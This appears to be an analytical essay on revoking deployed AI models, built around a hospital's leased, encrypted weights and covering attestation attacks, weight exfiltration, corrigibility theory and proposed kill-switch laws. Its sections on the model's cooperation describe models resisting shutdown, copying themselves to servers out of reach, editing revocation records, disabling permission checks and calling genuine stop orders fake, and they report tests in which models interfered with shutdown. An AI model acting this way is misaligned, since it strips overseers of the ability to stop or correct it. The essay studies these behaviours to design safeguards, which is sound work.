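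The connection to the broker also needs scrutiny. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of a protocol that uses attestation to set up secure connections. His team tried seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from relaying evidence from a genuine machine while the data went to a malicious one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* names Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp among the affected systems. The article doesn't mention the Weight Custody Manifest, which encrypts the model's key to a public key inside the evidence. A developer should still want a formal proof that this exchange resists relaying before using it.

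An intruder who obtains readable weights still has to get them out of the building. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, 140 gigabytes take about 19 minutes, so a 60-minute lease would expire too late to prevent the theft. If the hospital limits the servers' outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, the transfer takes about 31 hours. The limit would hardly affect the service, because discharge letters are tiny. It would also slow a model that tried to copy itself out.

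### A state with physical possession

A government that takes over the hospital can order the staff to cooperate and forbid them to tell anyone. The contract then has little force, because the developer would have to enforce it in that government's courts. The government can also afford to employ specialists to work on the servers for months.

Encryption still protects backups and servers that the state seizes after the broker starts refusing the key. It protects much less against a state that prepares while the model is running normally and the developer suspects nothing. If the developer can't accept a particular government having the weights, it shouldn't deliver them to a site that government could take over. Chip licences could add a second barrier, but only if the state had no unlicensed chips capable of running the model.

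### Proving that the weights are gone

After a revocation, the runtime at St Aldhelm's can send a signed message saying that it has wiped the key and cleared its memory. If the hardware is sound, the message is fairly good evidence about that runtime, subject to Siddique's warning on the Agentic AI Foundation's site about relying on a change of status in the software. But it reveals nothing about copies that the runtime never controlled:

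| Where a copy may be | Effect of wiping the key | What could show that the copy is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file or backup | Unreadable, if no other copy of the key exists | The developer doesn't need to know |
| Memory of the running server | None on weights already decrypted | A signed report, or switching the server off |
| Snapshot of an unprotected machine | None | A search of all the hospital's storage |
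| File made with an export function | None | A search, or a review showing that the approved runtime has no such function |
| Fine-tuned version on an ordinary disk | None | A search that can recognise altered weights |

Even a thorough search can't establish that no copy exists.

Cryptographers have a partial solution for a single device with a known amount of storage. The developer sends enough random data to fill the device completely, followed by a nonce, and asks for a fingerprint computed from both. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that answers correctly without outside help has no room left for the weights. Filling 20 terabytes of server disks over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 44 hours. The proof covers only those disks, so an administrator who had copied the weights to a portable drive the day before would still pass.

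### Altered copies and imitations

A hospital may want to train the model further on its own records, which is called fine-tuning. It can change all the weights, which produces a new file as large as the original, or train an adapter, a much smaller set of changes that the runtime applies to the original weights. An adapter is useless without the original model, so the hospital can keep it after a revocation. Developers that want to be able to revoke access should therefore prefer adapters.

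Compression also produces a different file. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of 16 shrinks version 3 from 140 gigabytes to 35, usually with a modest loss of quality. An auditor who searches the disks for the original file's fingerprint won't find this copy, and would have to compare parameter values or test how the suspected copy behaves.

The hospital can imitate the model without copying any weights. At 200 letters a day, it collects 73,000 examples a year, each paired with the patient record it was written from. It could train a small public model on these pairs to write similar letters. The imitation would probably be worse in general but might be adequate for this one task. It would also learn to leave out drug allergies. Encryption and attestation can't prevent this imitation because the hospital is entitled to read the letters, so only the contract can forbid it.

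### Partial remedies

Chuang and colleagues recommend checking where the hardware is. After they disclosed their attack, some services began to verify that a processor was in a secure cloud data centre, or to accept only listed processors in known secure locations. A server in the hospital's own basement isn't secure against the hospital. A list of accepted processors would still help the developer of version 3, because a stranger who extracted a key from some other processor couldn't use it to impersonate one of the two servers at St Aldhelm's. To keep the hospital away from its own servers, another company would have to lock them up elsewhere, but then patient data would leave the building.

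Occasional inspections are a weak safeguard. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. It also requires control of the server's operating system, which a host already has. Monthly inspections would leave more than 40,000 minutes unobserved between visits. Seals might reveal that someone had opened a server, and continuous cameras might reveal it sooner, but by then the host could have a copy of the weights.

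Tamper-resistant hardware is meant to stop a physical attack as it happens. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes new AMD chips with a sensor layer that detects physical tampering and stops a tampered chip from starting. They are specialised chips for uses such as defence systems and networking, not the server processors that run confidential virtual machines. AMD expects samples in the second half of 2027 and says that tamper-resistant doesn't mean tamper-proof. A sensor layer on one chip would also leave exposed the chip's connection to separate memory, which DDRop attacks. The enclosure that Petrie and colleagues proposed would cover both the chip and its memory, but nobody has built it.

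A developer can also mark each customer's copy by making tiny changes to the weights in a pattern that identifies the customer. If the copy appears online, the developer can tell whose it was. This raises p, the chance of discovery, which makes the contract a stronger deterrent. But the developer has to obtain the suspected copy or at least query it, and it can do neither if the host uses the model privately. Fine-tuning and compression may also blur the mark, and two customers who compare their copies can see where the files differ. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) includes methods for tracing models among the field's unsolved problems.

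If someone detects that a chip's signing key has leaked, the manufacturer can withdraw the chip's certificate, and every broker with an up-to-date list will then refuse that chip. A broker might detect a leak by noticing the same chip apparently operating in two places, but a careful host would avoid that. If a whole generation of chips is vulnerable and the manufacturer can't repair it, withdrawing all their certificates would also cut off every honest hospital that owns them. Withdrawing a certificate prevents only future releases of the key that decrypts the weights.

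Keeping part of the model on the developer's servers is the only remedy that doesn't depend on protected hardware. Suppose a hospital uses a model with 80 layers. The hospital runs the first 70 and sends the intermediate results to the developer, which runs the last ten and returns the next token. To revoke access, the developer stops responding, and the hospital can't produce text with only the 70 layers it has.

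This works like a lease that lasts for a single token, so every token needs a working connection. If each exchange takes 20 milliseconds, a 500-token letter takes ten seconds longer. The amount of data is also large. If the model represents each token with 8,192 two-byte numbers, the 7,000 tokens processed for a discharge letter produce about 115 megabytes.

Privacy is a harder problem, because the developer would run the last layers, which determine the words, and so could read every letter. The hospital could run both the first and last layers and leave the middle ones to the developer, but the intermediate results might still let someone reconstruct much of the text. St Aldhelm's forbids patient data from leaving the building, so it would have to refuse both arrangements. A customer without such a rule could use a fully hosted model and avoid most of the complexity. A determined host might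 also train replacements for the missing layers, though this gets harder the more layers the developer withholds.

### Published and stolen weights

None of these remedies can recover weights that are already public. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. OpenAI hosted GPT-4o, so in April 2025 it could revert to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights, and people were downloading the model more than three million times a month.

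The developer can still make a published model harder to obtain by asking Hugging Face to remove the file and cloud companies to stop offering the model. This mostly affects people who haven't downloaded it yet or who lack the hardware to run it themselves. The developer can also publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

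A developer could sue a company that continued to use stolen weights, and a court could order the company to stop. Prosecutors could charge the thief. If the developer published the weights itself, the licence may not allow it to withdraw permission. Legal measures work best against identifiable businesses with assets and a reputation, and are least effective against anonymous users and foreign governments.

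Stolen weights can be harder to deal with than published ones because the thief may never release them. The developer then has no download page to take down and no public copy to check for a customer's mark, and it may not even know about the theft. If it does find out, it first needs to know whether the thief has the key as well as the file. If the thief has only the file, the broker can refuse every further request and the file stays unreadable.

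A developer that is still deciding whether to publish a model can first offer limited access from its own servers. Casper and colleagues list such staged releases as a safeguard because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans while it still controls every copy.

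## Whether revocation depends on the model's cooperation

Some AI models work as agents that can run commands, change files and send messages. Version 3 at St Aldhelm's only reads records and writes text, so it has little opportunity to interfere with a revocation. But if the hospital later gave it tools for managing servers, including the two it runs on, it could alter the software meant to stop it.

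Some researchers seek a revocation channel that works whatever the model wants. Others hold that no channel is safe unless the model also has no reason to interfere with it. Here, "wants" is shorthand for acting as though the model had a goal, following the usage in *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024).

### Keeping the check out of the model's reach

Thornley gives MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as an example of a system that can be shut down without its cooperation. MuZero has no information about being turned off and can't prevent it, so its goals don't affect whether it shuts down. A developer can try to put a more capable model in the same position by limiting what it can access.

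A model affects the world only through its output, which other software may carry out as commands. If those commands can reach the component that checks permission, the model can disable the check. The check should therefore run in a protected environment separate from the model's tools, and the model should not have permission to change the check's code, settings, clock or keys. Nor should it have permission to change the revocation authority's records, since an agent that could edit the list of revoked customers could renew its own lease. OpenAI's Control Room similarly puts its check in the inference engine.

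The check should also ignore anything the model writes and accept only signed messages in a fixed format. If another language model decided whether to grant permission, or an administrator could override the check, a plausible explanation from the first model might be enough to keep it running.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that shutdown should depend on as little as possible, such as one small verified module. Engineers can read and test a short program that verifies signatures, but not everything a model with 70 billion parameters has learned about human wishes.

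### Conditions for a model that doesn't resist

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because one more intelligent than its designers might get around limits that had seemed solid. They compare this approach to adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread.

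They set five conditions for an agent with a shutdown button:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make someone else press it.
4. It creates other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. It otherwise pursues its normal goal.

Under their broader definition of corrigibility, the system must also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. An agent at St Aldhelm's that noticed a faulty lease check would have to tell the developer.

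It is hard to remove an agent's incentive to prevent a shutdown without giving it an incentive to cause one. Suppose an agent scores 10 if it keeps running, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press its shutdown button. The agent can change that chance to 10% or 90%, but doing either lowers its score for running to 9. The table gives the agent's expected score for three values that the designers might assign to being shut down.

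| Score for being shut down | Leaves the button alone | Makes a press less likely | Makes a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent leaves the button alone only in the middle row, where the two outcomes score the same. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five conditions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends their results on resistance to cover agents that see only part of their surroundings.

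### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue in *The Off-Switch Game* that uncertainty about what people want can give an agent a reason to accept being switched off. In their game, a robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it doesn't know how much the action it is considering is worth to them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by describing the action and letting the human allow it or press the off switch.

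Suppose, with invented figures, that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the human knows which it is and always decides correctly, the robot's options are worth:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switching off: 0
- Deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring to the human is best for the robot because the human blocks an action only when it would do harm. The robot would not benefit in this way from being disabled at random, for example by a lightning strike.

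Now suppose the human decides wrongly with probability ε, sometimes blocking a good action and sometimes allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 + 0.4 × ε × (−10) = 6 − 10ε

This is more than 2 only if ε is below 0.4. If the human makes mistakes more often than that, the robot does better by acting without asking.

The same calculation shows what happens as the robot becomes more confident. Let p be its probability that the action is good, and suppose p is at least 0.5. Acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10ε, so deferring is better only if

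ε < 1 − p

The robot gains by deferring only if the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. A robot that is 99% sure gains nothing by consulting a human who errs 2% of the time. If the robot is certain of its own judgement (p = 1), acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10 − 10ε, where ε is the human's error rate. It then gains nothing by deferring to a perfect human and expects to lose by deferring to anyone else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version of this result.

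"The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. The same reasoning is dangerous when an overconfident model applies it to its developer. But designers can't solve this by making the model as uncertain as possible, because it would then be less useful. For example, a model that asked a doctor to approve every sentence of a discharge letter would not save any time.

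Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn the action's value only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might have a reason to disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

### When the model is wrong about what people want

Carey shows how a programming error can defeat this approach. In his example, a system chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the human's wishes. In one case in ten, a sign error makes the system score the −50 outcome as +54. The faulty system takes the risky option whatever the human says, and ignores an instruction to shut down.

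The disaster happens in 5% of cases, and the human loses an average of 2.5 from it, more than the human can gain in all the other cases combined. The system's uncertainty doesn't help, because it covers only the human's wishes and not the system's own scoring.

Carey then hard-codes the system to obey shutdown instructions. The human can now order the safe option and shut the system down if it disobeys. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average, which supports putting the check outside the model's control. But when Carey adds a route that avoids the point where a shutdown instruction can take effect, the faulty system takes it and the expected loss returns. Compensating the system for being shut down prevents this if the route has a small drawback, but fails if the route has even a small benefit.

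A model can also have reason not to defer when its beliefs are correct but it knows something the human doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has code for deleting files. The assistant knows whether the code is old or new, and the human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and refusing to run the code is worth 0:

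| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. An assistant that cares only about the human's interests therefore does better by sometimes acting without asking. Garber and colleagues find that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. But if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, the human can safely make every decision.

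Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two more reasons an agent might not defer. It may not value learning, or it may not be sure that deferring would teach it people's actual preferences.

### Making the model neutral about when it stops

Thornley's 2024 paper proves that the problem affects a wider class of agents than Soares and colleagues considered. One of his theorems implies that more patient agents will sacrifice more now to prevent or cause a later shutdown. For example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one may give up the 50 to avoid being shut down in between. Developers can't simply make agents impatient, because useful work often requires patience.

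Thornley also doubts that developers can rely on training an agent to dislike tampering with its off switch. The agent may learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering its trainers thought of, or its aversion may be too weak to stop it when it has more to gain from tampering than it did in training.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, instead proposes training agents to prefer better results to worse ones when comparing two possible lives of the same length, but to have no preference between lives of different lengths. He compares this to someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefers mint with chips to plain mint. Adding chips to the mint doesn't make this person prefer it to pistachio, as it would if the two flavours had been exactly tied. Developers train these preferences by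 reducing the reward when an agent keeps choosing lives of the same length.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), the agents came close to the best possible scores for both neutrality and usefulness in simple grid games. But Thorstad points out that the usefulness score compares an agent only with others whose games last equally long. In his example, an agent can collect more coins by extending a game from two steps to five. An ordinary agent does so, while a neutral one chooses between the lengths at random, however many coins the longer game offers. A neutral agent that maintains the hospital's servers might likewise do nothing to prevent a crash that would stop it.

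Thorstad also questions whether the problem is as hard as Thornley's theorems suggest. The theorems describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request to stop is evidence that continuing would do harm, so an agent that cares about people's wishes may change its mind. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which drops something disgusting when told to. Thorstad argues that an agent would have to be badly mistaken about human wishes, or largely indifferent to them, to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, and he finds no adequate case for assuming either.

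Thornley, by contrast, wants a safeguard that still works if training fails to make an agent care about human wishes. A developer planning for revocation has good reason to want the same, because a training failure is one of the main reasons it might need to withdraw a model.

### What a remote channel adds to the game

The robot in the off-switch game knows that the human pressed the switch, but a remote order may be forged. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) is closer to the remote case because it treats shutdown as an instruction in a message that the AI can block or cause to be sent.

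In the earlier example, deferring to a perfect human is worth 6. If an intruder answers instead with probability q and always gives the wrong decision, deferring is worth 6 − 10q, so the robot should act without asking if q is above 0.4. If the intruder always orders a stop, deferring is worth 6(1 − q) and remains better until q reaches two-thirds. Signatures keep q low, which gives a cooperative model more reason to defer. But the runtime, rather than the model, should verify them, because a model with a reason to keep running would also have a reason to claim that a genuine order is fake.

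Deferring is also worth less when another copy of the model might carry out the blocked action. In the original game, pressing the switch prevents the harm. If another copy will carry out the action anyway with probability c, deferring is worth 6 − 4c, and its advantage over acting falls from 4 to 4(1 − c). Stopping one copy achieves nothing if another is certain to act, so when a fault affects every copy of version 3, the developer should revoke them all together.

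Copies can also make a model less likely to resist revocation. If its only goal is for patients to get their letters, and another model will write them, stopping it barely affects that goal. But an agent whose goal is to keep running has a reason to create a copy that the revocation channel can't reach, which is why Soares and colleagues require any agents it creates to obey shutdown commands too.

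A model that wants to keep running benefits if a stop order never arrives. Under a lease, it needs regular renewals, so it has an incentive to appear safe to whoever grants them. The developer should therefore base renewals on its own tests and records, and give little weight to the model's account of itself.

### Evidence from tests

Thorstad reports that some leading models interfered with shutdown in tests by Schlatter and colleagues, and that Google DeepMind researchers eliminated the behaviour in three models by giving clearer instructions. Thornley's 2025 paper cites research from 2024 and 2025 to support the claim that agents could copy themselves to new servers.

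The shutdown tests used an artificial task in which resisting did no significant harm, so they are weak evidence of what a model would do when more was at stake. The effect of clearer instructions suggests that some of the apparent resistance was confusion about which instruction took priority. Developers can reduce that confusion by stating in advance that an instruction to stop overrides any unfinished task.

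Cullen and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that current agents were too weak to be an immediate threat. Three months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This makes the paper's reassurance harder to rely on, although the break-in was not an attempt to avoid shutdown.

Encrypted weights are as useless to a model that copies itself as to a human host if the model's tools run outside the protected environment that holds the key.

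## Who may order a revocation

The developer of St Aldhelm's model controls the leases and the decryption key, so it can revoke the model. It could also give those powers to a regulator or divide them among several organisations, and a government could order the developer to use them. The choice affects how quickly the model stops, who bears the consequences of a mistake and who could abuse the power.

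### Five possible authorities

St Aldhelm's is both the host and the customer. If the hospital rented machines from a cloud company, the company would be the host, and the company and the hospital could each stop the model in their own way.

| Authority | How fast it can stop the model | Who loses most from a mistaken stop | How it might misuse the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Within 66 minutes, by refusing to renew a 60-minute lease | The hospital and its patients | Threatens a stop to win a price rise |
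| Cloud company as host | In seconds, by cutting the power | Its customers | Favours its own models over a competitor's |
| Customer | At once, by no longer using the model | The customer and the people it serves | Keeps a dangerous model because it is useful |
| National government | In hours, by ordering the developer or host to act | Users, including those abroad | Puts pressure on a company or another country |
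| Group | When the last member it needs has agreed | Users, unless they have seats in the group | Members block a necessary stop |

The host can act fastest, but it may not know when to act. A doctor at St Aldhelm's might notice that one discharge letter omits an allergy, while the developer, which receives complaints from many hospitals, can recognise a fault in the model. If a foreign group is using a model to attack other systems, a government's intelligence service may find out first.

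The parties also bear different shares of the harm. Let q be the probability that version 3 has a dangerous fault, c the cost of stopping it, and h the harm if it is faulty and keeps running. Taking everyone's interests together, stopping is worthwhile if qh > c. But a party that bears a share k of the cost and a share s of the harm gains from stopping only if

q > (k/s) × (c/h)

Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping the model costs $20,000 and a fault would do $1 million of harm. The model should then be stopped once the probability of a fault exceeds 2%. If the hospital bears 95% of the cost of stopping but only 20% of the harm, because injured patients bear much of the rest, it waits too long, until the probability reaches 9.5%. If the developer bears 5% of the cost and, through lawsuits and lost sales, 50% of the harm, it stops the model too readily, at a probability of 0.2%.

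A group can balance these interests but takes longer. If five members respond after 5, 10, 20, 60 and 240 minutes, a majority can decide after 20 minutes, but a unanimous decision takes four hours. The California Attorney General's *REGULATES CERTAIN LARGE ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE (AI) COMPANIES* (2026) summarises a proposed ballot initiative to create a state commission of seven appointed members. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office, the commission could issue emergency orders to address imminent catastrophic harm. Seven members are less likely than one official to act rashly, but a hospital in another country would have no say in their decisions.

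The best authority depends on the decision. The hospital should always be able to stop its own copy. The developer is best placed to pause a faulty version everywhere, provided it shares the cost. A government order makes most sense when both refuse to act and outsiders are in danger. A group is better suited to approving a restart, because there is usually time to deliberate.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

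Ted Lieu's bill would let the US government order a shutdown. The US House of Representatives draft is dated 13 July 2026, and Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill on 23 July. The bill covers companies that operate an advanced AI system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar mechanism, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue. The computing power used to develop the system must also have cost more than $100 million at market prices.

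The Department of Homeland Security would write the rules through the director of its cybersecurity agency. Besides the capabilities to stop inference, cut off users and shut the system down, the department would have to consider requiring milder measures. These include throttling the system's output, disabling one of its capabilities and moving dependent services to an earlier version, as the hospital would do by returning to version 2. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes throttling as a requirement, but the draft lets the department decide whether to require it.

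The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that one of these incidents had occurred:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator had not intended, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
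- It concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escaped control, for example by pursuing an unintended goal in a high-stakes setting or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The secretary could not issue an order merely because an incident seemed likely. Incidents during structured testing would not count either, which could exclude some of the cases that prompted the bill. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that lawmakers cite an OpenAI model that exceeded the boundaries of its testing environment. Lawyers could dispute whether such an escape counts as part of the test.

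A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force during this time, so a model could be off for a week before the company got an answer. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The draft sets no end date for an order and gives no right to appeal to a hospital that loses its model.

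### Copies on other people's machines

The draft bill doesn't expressly cover copies that customers run. It would require a company to be able to stop inference "of a covered technology of such covered entity". The department could argue that version 3 is still the developer's technology when it runs in the hospital's basement. The developer could reply that the bill defines covered companies by the services they host, and that it requires a company under an order to notify other operators but has no provision for stopping them.

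If the department's reading prevailed, covered companies could hardly deliver readable weights to anyone, because they would have no technical way to stop those copies. They would have to use leases and control the keys, or host every model themselves. On the narrower reading, a developer could comply by closing its own service, even if version 3 kept running at St Aldhelm's.

The hospital is not a covered company, since it earns nothing from selling AI services. A large cloud company that hosts the model might be covered, and the department could then act through it. A developer that delivers encrypted weights but hosts nothing may fall outside the bill. The department could address some of these gaps by rule, since it would have to update its definitions every year and consider how developers make their weights available.

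### Other federal bills and the White House

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let companies decide when to use it. Kennedy tried to advance the bill by unanimous consent on 16 September. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

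Paul's example is a fair warning about a broad mandate. Under Lieu's thresholds, most medical software would not need its own switch, but a prescription program that relied on a large company's model would still fail if the government shut that model down.

The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would instead let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike with the emergency orders in Lieu's bill, the secretary could act before an incident occurred. But a ban on further development might not stop customers from using a model they already have.

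President Trump opposes new AI regulation. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes his post of 14 September warning that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) adds that he wants American companies to keep advancing so they stay ahead of China.

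These reasons apply to AI regulation in general, and Trump's own administration had made Anthropic suspend two models in June. The government therefore still has some power to stop a model if Lieu's bill is rejected, but officials have to rely on laws written for other purposes, without the appeal deadlines and the report to Congress that the bill would require.

In mid-November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was still describing a lack of federal AI rules. Paul's objection stopped Kennedy's bill from passing without a vote but didn't defeat it. If Congress hasn't passed these bills when its term ends on 3 January 2027, they lapse and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

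### California's second attempt

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The final bill defined a full shutdown as halting the training of a covered model and the operation of the model and its derivatives wherever the developer controlled them, so a developer would not have had to stop a copy that someone else controlled.

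The bill separately required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models. This would have applied to a big cloud company but not to a hospital with two servers. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face all criticised SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports complaints of "technically infeasible requirements". The bill avoided one such requirement, recalling downloaded weights, by covering only copies under the developer's control.

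Newsom returned to the idea of a kill switch on 18 September 2026, in an executive order that told state agencies to consult experts and recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The order did not itself impose a switch. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), the experts were to consider a switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would continually verify.

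The resulting report recommends letting state officials halt a model when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of it. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. An investigation would follow every order.

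CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system themselves. Developers would therefore get the first chance to act, but the state could overrule one that acted too late. California could also act on evidence of an imminent threat, whereas under Lieu's draft the homeland security secretary would have to wait until one of the listed incidents had occurred.

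The recommendations face the same difficulty with copies outside the developer's control. According to Khaberni's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a Jordanian news report, the experts acknowledge that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable. They want developers to plan shutdowns with cloud companies, which helps with rented machines but not with a hospital's own server.

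None of this was law in early December. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and Newsom planned a second order so that agencies could start preparing. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into the law". In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, said that lawmakers would meet for about two hours on 7 December and then adjourn until 4 January, the day Becerra takes office. He thought they were unlikely to act before then.

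### What a recall means in Europe

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, but not separately for models. A withdrawal is meant to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall is meant to get a system that users already have returned to its provider, taken out of service or disabled. If the same meanings apply to models, removing a download page is a withdrawal, while a recall also covers the copies people already have.

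The developer can disable an encrypted copy at St Aldhelm's by ending the lease and withholding the key, but it can only ask people who hold readable weights to delete them. The definition refers to measures "aiming to achieve" these results, so a provider might comply with a recall request without stopping every copy.

The Commission sends its request under Article 93 to the provider, not the hospital. A model built only to summarise patient records might not count as general-purpose. If it didn't, national market regulators would have to use their own powers over AI systems.

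### The hospital's contract

Since the laws say so little about copies on a customer's machines, the contract has to settle when the developer may use its control of the lease. The developer and St Aldhelm's could agree on terms such as these:

| Subject | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Grounds | A fault that endangers patients, an intrusion, theft of the weights, unpaid fees or a binding government order |
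| Notice | None for a dangerous fault or an intrusion; 90 days for unpaid fees |
| Emergency use | Up to 120 emergency summaries after the lease ends, but no discharge letters |
| Fallback service | Version 2, plus a smaller model that needs no key |
| Testing | A drill every three months, one of them each year at night |
| Liability | The developer pays half the hospital's loss from any stop on the agreed grounds and all of it from any other |
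| Restoration | A decision within five days, with approval from four of the five signers |

The list of grounds for revocation should be complete, so that the developer can't invent a reason during a dispute over price. During the notice period, the developer keeps renewing the lease. If the hospital misses a payment in October, it should still have its summaries in December.

A contract can't allow the developer to disobey a lawful government order, but it can require the developer to tell the hospital about the order and to use every available appeal. This promise would be valuable under Lieu's bill because only the developer could ask the secretary to reconsider, and only within 48 hours.

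The liability term corrects the incentives calculated above. If the developer pays half the hospital's loss from a stop, the developer's share of the total cost rises from 5% to 52.5%. The developer then stops version 3 when the probability of a fault reaches 2.1%, close to the best threshold of 2%. The hospital's own threshold also falls, from 9.5% to 4.75%. The hospital should have to pay for any use of the model after it receives a revocation notice, except the agreed emergency summaries.

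The contract must also cover the developer's bankruptcy. If the company closes and its servers go offline, every lease runs out even though nobody has decided to revoke access. The parties could appoint another organisation to take over renewals and give it copies of the keys and the list of revoked versions. That organisation would need the expertise to withdraw a faulty version as well as to keep a good one running.

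If the developer misses the five-day deadline for a decision on restoring access, the hospital should get its fees back and be free to change supplier. This gives the developer a reason to repair the model promptly without forcing anyone to approve a version that is still dangerous.

### What a revocation drill should measure

A drill should use the same staff, keys and servers as a real revocation. It should also test what happens if the hospital blocks the developer's messages. St Aldhelm's could let one server communicate normally and disconnect the other from the developer, while the emergency department uses its smaller model. With a 60-minute lease, renewals every ten minutes and a five-minute grace period, a successful drill might go like this:

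| Time | Connected server | Disconnected server |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | A doctor reports a simulated fault | The same report applies |
| 14:20 | Renews its lease | Renews its lease |
| 14:22 | Continues | Staff block its connection |
| 14:25 | The developer decides to revoke version 3 | Receives nothing |
| 14:31 | Has stopped and cleared its memory | Continues |
| 14:34 | Serves version 2 | Continues |
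| 15:26 | Continues with version 2 | Has stopped and cleared its memory |

The revocation delay is six minutes on the connected server and 61 minutes on the other, both within the 66-minute limit. The 25 minutes before the decision should be measured separately, because faster software can't shorten them. A workstation should send each server a test request every few seconds and record the last answer, because a runtime can report success while the model is still producing output.

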